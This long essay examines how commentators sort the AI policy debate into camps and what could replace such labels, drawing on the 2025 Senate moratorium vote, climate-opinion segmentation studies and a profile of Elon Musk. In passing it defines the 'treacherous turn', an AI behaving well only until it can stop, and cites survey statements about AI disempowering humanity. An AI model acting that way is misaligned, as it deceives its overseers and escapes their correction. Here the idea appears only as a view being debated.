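On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium began as a ten-year ban on state regulation, but lawmakers later changed it to deny certain federal subsidies to states that regulated AI, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Its supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. They included technology leaders and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

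People with little in common opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, feared that technology companies would keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", as Hendrix (2025) reports in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, defended state consumer laws against robocalls and deepfakes. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, presented the result as a victory for states' rights. Megan Garcia, who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, thought a moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products without consequences.

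Justen calls the opponents a "horseshoe coalition" because it joined Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul to Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The coalition is a good example of an incompletely theorised agreement, because Bannon and Warren didn't need to agree about superintelligence, or much else, to want states to keep their powers.

The count of 99 nevertheless overstates how many senators agreed. Hours before the vote, the moratorium had seemed likely to survive in some form. Blackburn was negotiating with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, over a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and performers. Cruz said it would have "passed easily" if she hadn't withdrawn. After the deal collapsed, he voted to remove his own proposal. The lone dissenter, Thom Tillis, opposed Trump's wider budget bill, so his vote may not be good evidence of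 his views on AI either.

Blackburn also said states should keep their powers until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. She might therefore accept future limits on state laws, unlike people who object to any such limits.

The coalition stayed together in November 2025, when supporters tried to put similar language into a defence bill and more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it. In December, Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The coalition, whose members agreed on little more than what they opposed, had stopped Congress twice but couldn't stop the president from issuing the order.

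### What common ground can hide

Some critics think people who seek common ground tend to find it by avoiding the most important questions. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes policy meetings where people often apologise before expressing doubts about AGI. Salvaggio argues that words everyone can support, such as "safety" and "responsibility", create a temporary overlap between incompatible worldviews. In his account, people who think AGI is inevitable developed this vocabulary, so participants discuss how to stop AGI from controlling society and avoid asking how AI companies might control it.

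Salvaggio relies mainly on his own experience of such meetings. The joint statement is partly a counterexample, because Narayanan and Kapoor state their doubts openly in it. But the statement is organised around strong AGI, which matters far more to one side than to the other. The people who welcomed Tegmark's attempt to split the AI safety community had a similar worry about alliances that depend on an ambiguous name.

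Stix and Maas raise some of these problems themselves. An agreement made without settling the reasons for it may break down suddenly when circumstances change, and nobody will know in advance where it will fail. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. If people agree only on something as vague as "responsible AI", they may lose the chance to debate the principle and still have no usable rule.

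The joint statement calls for transparency requirements for developers and regular testing of their models by independent auditors. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Both groups can say they support auditing, but a company that dislikes its auditor's findings would be in a very different position under a law than under a voluntary accord. Stix and Maas therefore advise tying agreements to specific policies.

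The long-run disagreement also remains. The *AI 2027* authors consider strong AGI more likely than not within ten years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, argues that the normal-technology view remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish the writer shares.

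This disagreement matters little for some policies and is decisive for others. Let q be the probability that strong AGI arrives within a decade. The expected value of a policy is then

q × (value if strong AGI arrives) + (1 − q) × (value if it doesn't).

A law that protects whistleblowers might be worth 5 if strong AGI is coming and 1 if it isn't, so it would be worth having however likely strong AGI is. A long pause in AI development might be worth 9 if strong AGI is coming and −1 if it isn't, so it would be worthwhile only if the probability of strong AGI were above 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why people with very different forecasts can support the same whistleblower law and disagree about a pause.

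The joint statement contains no position on whether to slow AI development, which had become the main public dispute by September 2026. Lifland, who co-wrote it, now wants a pause as soon as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about the speed of development because they think AI's effects depend mainly on its deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that shared policies matter more than shared beliefs, because if the two sides can't enact the easy measures, more radical ones have little chance. But a government that passed only the easy measures might feel it had dealt with the problem.

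The easy measures could still inform a decision about a pause. Auditors with access to the laboratories could report how much AI research still depends on people, which would give Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor better evidence about how soon strong AGI might arrive.

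## What camp maps are good for, and what could replace them

Reporters, voters and legislators often have to decide whom to listen to before any auditor has reported, and they can get an answer from a map of camps in a few minutes. Defenders of such maps argue that newcomers need somewhere to start and that readers should know which groups have power through money and lobbyists. They add that a name helps people who share a position find each other, and that knowing someone's camp makes it easier to guess their opinions. Any one of these reasons could be good even if the others are bad.

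### A first map for newcomers

The AI debate is hard for newcomers to follow. The Straits Times' *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* describes ordinary readers struggling to keep up with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "pacing the frontier", and with a growing list of doomsday scenarios.

Justen wrote *A guide to the AI tribes* for people who have to catch up quickly. It began as a talk for journalists about to start reporting on AI, and its history is probably the most useful part. He starts in about 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list for people who wanted technology to free humanity from its biological limits. Its members included a teenage Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible. At a party in 2010 he introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to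 the investor Peter Thiel, who gave DeepMind its first major investment within weeks. A reporter who knows this will be less surprised that people in opposing camps have known each other for decades, or that some of them have changed sides.

The strongest objection is that newcomers are the least able to notice a mistake in a camp map. A specialist who sees Amodei listed as a doomer will recognize the error, but a new reporter may waste an interview asking him why he wants to stop AI.

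Maps of this debate also go out of date quickly. In March 2023 Semafor contrasted Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, with the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, who hadn't. By September 2026 Sam Altman, Hassabis and Satya Nadella had all backed some form of slower or more deliberate development. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, another 2023 guide, warned that the groups could be "fairly fluid" and that insiders disagreed about basic definitions.

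Some mapmakers have tried to correct the two-sided story by adding more camps. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* argues that the public and policymakers are confused because the debate has three sides. One side is the "pragmatists", who worry most about AI and power and include Timnit Gebru, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the national-security analyst Klon Kitchen. This correctly shows newcomers that some critics of AI fit neither of the usual camps. But Gebru writes about the harm companies do to people with little power, and Kitchen mainly about threats to the United States, so their worries about power have little in common.

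The New York Times map in Business Standard has a middle group and a group of people whose positions have shifted, and it sorts politicians separately from executives. Even so, it puts two Republican leaders with similar views under opposite headings. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, is under "Regulate", although he wants a "light touch" that doesn't slow innovation or give ground in the AI race. Mike Johnson is under "Don't regulate", although he acknowledges that the risks are rising. Both worry about falling behind. The main difference seems to be that Thune is helping to write a bill and Johnson is in no hurry to pass one.

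Readers can discover this because the newspaper printed a short profile under each name. The headings helped them find the politicians, and the profiles explained what each one thought. A map can therefore be a good index for newcomers, as long as they read the entries.

### Money, meetings and lobbyists

Another defence is that camps are organisations as well as sets of opinions, so naming them describes who has power. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* presents nearly all the testimony, manifestos and declarations about AI as battles between factions. On this view, a writer who reports only the arguments misses much of what is happening.

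Justen is more precise about what makes a group. He counts people as a tribe if they meet four conditions:

1. They see AI as something larger than a new product or the subject of their day job.
2. They share core beliefs about AI and ways of framing it.
3. They feel camaraderie with others who share those beliefs.
4. They share some infrastructure, such as annual events, funders or online forums.

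The normal-technology view easily meets the condition about beliefs, because Narayanan and Kapoor set theirs out in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of more than 15,000 words. Justen excludes it because it fails the condition about infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor do have influence, though. Narayanan says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that they have long advised policymakers, and Justen himself calls their essay a canonical view against which others measure their own. His map therefore shows organised power well but influential ideas poorly. He reduces the problem by describing the view in a separate section for groups that didn't qualify.

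Justen also excludes the "China hawks", for a different reason. Nearly everyone in Washington says America must beat China, but they use the slogan to support opposite policies. AI safety advocates say regulation would help because people adopt technology they trust, while the Tech Right says companies would do better without regulation. One side wants to deny China advanced chips, and the other wants to sell chips widely so that the world depends on American technology. Justen suggests asking which policy a speaker is using China to argue for. His conditions are useful here because they keep people who share only a slogan from being counted as a camp.

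Justen's map can also explain conflicts that don't show up in a list of positions. The New York Times puts President Trump under "Don't regulate", but Justen describes two tribes competing for influence in Trump's White House. When Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, David Sacks of the Tech Right stood beside him. Steve Bannon, a leading voice of the MAGA base, called the order "entirely unenforceable" and accused "tech bros" of turning Trump's supporters against him. Knowing about both groups would help someone predict what the administration will do next.

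The best objection to this defence is that writers can report financial ties directly, without sorting anyone into a camp, and that these ties often cross camp boundaries. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $530 million on the risks of advanced AI since 2016. It also gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, about $30 million in return for a board seat. Helen Toner, who later held that seat, took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Dustin Moskovitz, the organisation's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. AFP's map puts Anthropic's head among the doomers and OpenAI in the cautious middle, so readers can't tell from it that both companies received money from the same source.

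Justen's disclosure is a good example of direct reporting. He works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and he tells readers that its funder, Coefficient Giving, is a major player in the story. This is more useful than calling him a member of the AI safety tribe, because readers learn who funds his employer and can decide for themselves how much it matters.

Still, readers of a long list of grants and board seats need someone to tell them that many of the recipients know each other and attend the same events, and a name for the group saves repeating this. The name does little harm if it refers to organisations, but becomes misleading when a writer uses it for everyone who agrees with those organisations.

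### Finding allies

A name can help people with an unusual worry find others who share it. In the 2010s few academics or journalists took artificial general intelligence seriously. LessWrong was one of the few places where people did, and Greg Brockman, later OpenAI's president, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group while working at the payments company Stripe. Much of today's research on AI safety might have started later if its founders hadn't been able to find each other.

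The objection is that people who come for one belief find a whole community, with its other beliefs and its sense of who matters. Justen thinks all his tribes have developed echo chambers, hero worship and a habit of ignoring inconvenient evidence, at least to some degree. Effective altruism illustrates the difficulty for members who disagree. Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation. He still considers himself one because he accepts the movement's principles, but he thinks slowing AI has become almost sacred to many members.

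Barnett's example also shows how to disagree without starting another camp. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he lists the ideas that make him more optimistic. One is scepticism about the "treacherous turn", the idea that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. He adds that some of his views may be popular among effective altruists. A reader can accept one of his ideas and reject another, which would be harder if he had only called himself an AI optimist.

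A campaign can also unite people around a demand instead of an identity. Someone who signs a call for a pause can find thousands of allies without having to agree with them on anything else. This gives people most of what they need from a camp when they want to change one law, but less when they need years of community and funding to work on an unpopular problem, as the early safety researchers did.

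One of Justen's readers proposed adding another tribe to his map, the Catholic ethicists. The Vatican published guidelines on AI in January 2025, and the reader expected more public confrontations like the one between the Pope and Marc Andreessen later that year. Catholic ethicists may well meet all four conditions, since the Church has long had its own conferences and funders. Adding them improves the map because secular writers overlook them, but it might also encourage Catholics who disagree about AI to think they should have a common position.

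### What climate researchers learned from six segments

Researchers have tested the claim that a person's type helps predict their opinions much more thoroughly for climate change than for AI. In *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns*, Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2011) surveyed 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 about their beliefs, behaviour, policy preferences and interest in the subject. They used latent class analysis to sort people into six segments, each making up 7 to 33 percent of the population. The segments, known as "Global Warming's Six Americas", are the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive.

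Maibach and colleagues found that the segments formed a continuum, with the most worried and active people at one end. A typology can be useful even if it divides a continuous scale. Shirt sizes, for example, divide a continuous range of chest measurements, and they help a shop decide how many shirts of each size to order.

Unlike most maps of the AI debate, the Six Americas come from a survey that can be repeated. Researchers assign people to segments by their answers and count how many belong to each. According to the Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises climate campaigners, the Alarmed and Concerned together grew from 47 percent of Americans in 2014 to 54 percent in 2024, while the Cautious shrank from 23 to 18 percent. Readers can't tell from AFP's guide whether the number of doomers is growing, because nobody knows how many there were before.

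Researchers have copied the method widely. *The Five Canadas of Climate Change* lists versions for India, Australia, Germany, Singapore, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and notes that some scholars have raised important concerns about the limits of segmentation. One limit is that a person's segment on one subject may reveal little about their views on another. *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments* found that people who are sceptical about climate science can be enthusiastic about vaccines, so the climate segments would be an unreliable guide to which Australians reject scientific experts in general.

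Segments are supposed to help campaigners choose messages. The Alarmed and Concerned mostly want to hear about solutions, while the Cautious and Doubtful want to know more about causes and evidence. In one experiment, people watched one of four short videos on subjects such as the scientific consensus, the effects of warming and possible solutions. People whose video suited their segment were five percentage points more likely to move to a more engaged segment than those who watched a video meant for others. This modest benefit supports the idea that different people need different information.

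Other results are less encouraging for tailored messages. A month of online advertising aimed at Republicans in two evenly divided voting districts increased their understanding of climate change by several percentage points, but only a comparison with advertisements meant for everyone could show whether the tailoring helped. A much larger experiment, published in February 2026, tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with about the same effect on Democrats and Republicans. None of them increased donations to environmental causes.

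The two experiments don't contradict each other, because a party isn't the same as a segment, and two Republicans may have quite different questions about the climate. Messages may therefore work better when they answer people's questions than when they appeal to a group's supposed values. The Climate Advocacy Lab adds that campaigns have changed beliefs more easily than support for policies, and that messages sometimes backfire.

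People who want to explain AI risk to the public would probably benefit more from knowing whether listeners doubt that AI will become powerful or doubt that it could escape control than from knowing whether they like the word "doomer".

### Dividing the public by its views on AI

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to AI, using an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults. Six questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, lost jobs and reduced human connection. Three more asked whether people were excited or concerned about AI overall, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

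| Segment | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Concern varies, but is often low; 44% are more excited than concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about most of the six risks |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about most of them |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Concern close to the top of the scale |

These look like four steps on one scale of worry. The statistics support this reading. Rafe and colleagues compared models with between one and seven classes, using a score that penalises complexity, and every additional class improved the score. This is what we would expect if people differed by degree, because dividing a continuous scale into more classes always fits it a little better. They chose four classes because further classes improved the score less, and because the five-class model included a group of only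 1.5 percent of respondents. These are sensible reasons for choosing a convenient number, but they don't show that the American public contains four kinds of people.

The survey is careful, but the names of its segments would mislead a reader who saw them without an explanation. The "AI Ambivalent" are the most enthusiastic of the four groups and the most likely to trust AI. "Moderate Skeptics" are sceptical about AI itself, whereas the sceptics in the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe.

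The segments help a little in predicting policy views. About 65 percent of the Concerned Pragmatists thought that regulation had not gone far enough, compared with 44 percent of the Moderate Skeptics. The individual worries predicted views on regulation even less well. Rafe and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one, to measure how closely the answers were connected. The six worries had values of 0.33 to 0.45 with each other, but only 0.09 to 0.17 with opinions on regulation. The difference may be partly because the regulation question had fewer possible answers.

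People who worried more about AI also thought that speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers were worse problems in their communities. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence that a general outlook shapes people's views of many risks. It could also mean that some people choose strong answers on any survey, in which case the "Extreme Alarm" label would partly reflect that habit.

Segments based on other characteristics seem to predict even less. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) divided Latin Americans into four classes by their circumstances, politics, trust in institutions and views of the economy, but used nothing about AI. The "Disillusioned Pessimists" were consistently the most afraid that AI would take their jobs, but the classes differed only slightly.

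None of this tests the doomer and accelerationist camps, because the Pew questions didn't cover extinction or superintelligence. It does suggest a reasonable defence of using camps to make predictions. If a canvasser knows nothing else about a voter, the voter's segment predicts their views better than a guess would. But journalists usually know more about the people they write about. They can usually find a senator's views on AI with a short search, so they should compare her camp with her own statements, not with a guess.

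Even among people who work on AI, knowing someone's camp sometimes doesn't help predict their answer to a question. Qureshi describes long, off-the-record interviews in which researchers at the leading laboratories were asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them had no idea, whatever their beliefs about AI or politics.

### Other ways to describe a disagreement

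The simplest substitute for a label is a plain description of what someone believes. A description would help with "normal technology", for example, because the label covers technologies on the scale of electricity, which Yascha Mounk thought sounded "pretty abnormal" when he interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion.

Part of the trouble with the phrase "normal technology" is that it combines three claims. AI Snake Oil calls it a description of present AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation about how to treat it. A writer could replace the label with one sentence: "Narayanan thinks that AI will transform society over decades, and that people can control it without drastic policies." Few readers would conclude from this that he thinks nothing is happening. The sentence is about twenty words long, which is reasonable in an article but too long for a headline.

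A list of cruxes takes more work. A reporter covering the argument over a slowdown could organise an article by question: whether China would keep to an agreement, whether outsiders could detect cheating, and whether careful developers can make superintelligence safe. Amodei and Yudkowsky would disagree on the last question, while Thune and Johnson would have similar views on the first. The main difficulty is that people seldom say publicly what would change their minds, so the reporter would have to ask. Identifying the cruxes may not bring the two sides much closer, as Rosenberg and colleagues found, but readers would know what they were arguing about.

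In 2023, Rob Bensinger of MIRI complained that discussions of AI risk on Twitter were about which tribe people belonged to, and published a chart called the "AI Views Snapshot" to get people away from camps. It lists statements about AI, and people mark how likely they think each one is. Several concern "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science and engineering. They include the claims that it will exist by 2035, that it could disempower humanity within ten years of being built, and that it will do so. Others concern whether governments will be reasonable and whether never building such AI would be a tragedy. People can also mark which answers they think a reasonable and informed person might give.

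In Mindplex, the futurist David Wood welcomed the snapshots as a way out of a conversation he thought had become stuck. They have clear advantages over p(doom). For example, the chart can record that someone thinks AI will soon be able to take over but is very unlikely to do so. One user built a spreadsheet so people could compare their answers statement by statement.

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, posted a snapshot that seemed to contradict itself. Tang thought STEM+ AI was almost certain to exist by 2035 but very unlikely to exist by 2100. Tang explained that AI would help human scientists improve so much that it would no longer be better than the best of them. Most people would find this view unusual, and it fits no camp. The chart made it visible, so somebody could ask about it.

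Other users found the statements ambiguous. One wondered whether "disempower humanity" was the right phrase, since most individuals have never had much control over the future. Another objected that the chart didn't define "an AI", and that much depended on whether the term meant a program that answers questions or one that runs continuously with goals of its own. Like Field's survey, the snapshots concentrate too narrowly on takeover and extinction and ignore subjects such as copyright. Reading a chart full of probabilities also takes patience, so the format suits people who are already interested in AI but not most newspaper readers.

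Polls could extend the idea from individuals to communities. In one series on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers and a panel of 15 researchers answer the same controversial questions about alignment. The organisers started it partly because people had very different impressions of where the alignment community stood. Outsiders who describe that community as a camp are probably guessing if its own members can't agree on what it thinks.

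The oldest of these methods is to restate an opponent's view until the opponent accepts it. The mathematician Anatol Rapoport recommended this in 1960 as a first step in any debate. The economist Bryan Caplan later proposed a stricter version, the "ideological Turing test", in which people argue for the other side and pass if judges can't tell them from real supporters. Either method would probably have caught Amodei's claim that the pessimists assume an AI with a single goal. The *AI 2027* and normal-technology writers did something similar in their joint statement.

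People who know each other well also need to talk through their views. In one exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant thought another writer had distorted someone's views so badly that the writer must have been careless or dishonest. After they talked, the participant concluded that the writer had honestly failed to understand that this person feared an AI takeover and wanted regulation to prevent one. A label or an accusation of bad faith would not have corrected the mistake.

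Restating a view takes time and a willing opponent, and it doesn't settle the disagreement. The two groups in the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues could summarise each other's arguments well but still disagreed widely at the end. Journalists can use a quicker version by asking the people they describe whether a sentence about their beliefs is accurate. They don't need to ask for approval of the criticism that follows.

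### Describing Elon Musk

Musk is a good test of these methods because he has funded AI companies, run one and warned that the technology could go badly wrong. AFP's guide mentions him twice without placing him in any camp. A short profile of him might read as follows:

Musk was OpenAI's first investor, and he backed it partly because he didn't trust Google with AI. In March 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That July he launched xAI, which trains such models. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Musk posted that "Dario is right".

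The table compares it with shorter descriptions, including the heading that the New York Times gave him and the name of Tegmark's camp A.

| Description | Length | What it gets right | What it gets wrong or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doomer" | 1 word | He has long put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent | He runs a company that builds AI |
| "Accelerationist" | 1 word | He founded xAI and spent heavily to elect Trump | He has argued for regulation and twice supported slowing down |
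| "Shifted" | 1 word | His record doesn't fit a single camp | What changed, and in which direction |
| "Race to superintelligence safely" | 4 words | xAI competes with the other leading companies | His support for slowing the race |
| The profile | 60 words | The order of events, and the tension between his words and his conduct | His spending on Trump, and what he would do next |

"Shifted" may be the least accurate of these, although it sounds the most cautious. In the New York Times' own profile in Business Standard, Musk's statements about the danger hardly change. He has long given roughly the same odds and has argued for regulation. His conduct changed more, when he started building the technology he had wanted others to pause.

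Tegmark's division has the same problem. Musk signed Tegmark's 2023 letter, which would have made him look like a member of camp B. None of the heads of the leading American AI companies whom Tegmark invited signed the 2025 statement, so by that test Musk presumably belongs in camp A. That label describes xAI's actions reasonably well, but not Musk's reasons for them. He may think superintelligence is inevitable, as camp A does, or he may simply trust himself more than his rivals.

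The profile isn't neutral either. ITPro Today reported in 2023 that some people suspected the pause was meant to help Musk catch up, and placing the letter just before the launch of xAI encourages that suspicion without stating it. The same facts also fit a man who has distrusted other people's control of AI since he invested in OpenAI. Adding his support for Trump, who rejected the executives' calls for limits, would make him look more like an accelerationist. So a profile can also be a caricature if the writer chooses the facts badly. But readers can check each sentence of a profile without first having to find out what the writer means by a label like "doomer".

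Most articles have room for sixty-word profiles. Fifteen of them would total 900 words, and The New York Times ran 18 entries of roughly this kind in one piece. Sixty words is too long for a headline or a passing mention, where a ten-word description such as "Musk, who runs xAI and has called for slower development" would not mislead readers.

Justen ends his guide by asking readers not to choose a tribe. He compares AI commentary to sports fandom, with each side cheering or jeering at every new model, and says he used the word "tribe" so that it wouldn't sound like a compliment. He calls the tribal view a lens that people should put on and also take off. In Musk's case, taking it off would mean asking whether he would slow xAI down if his competitors carried on. The answer isn't in the labels or the profile, and it probably matters more to anyone negotiating a slowdown than his camp does.
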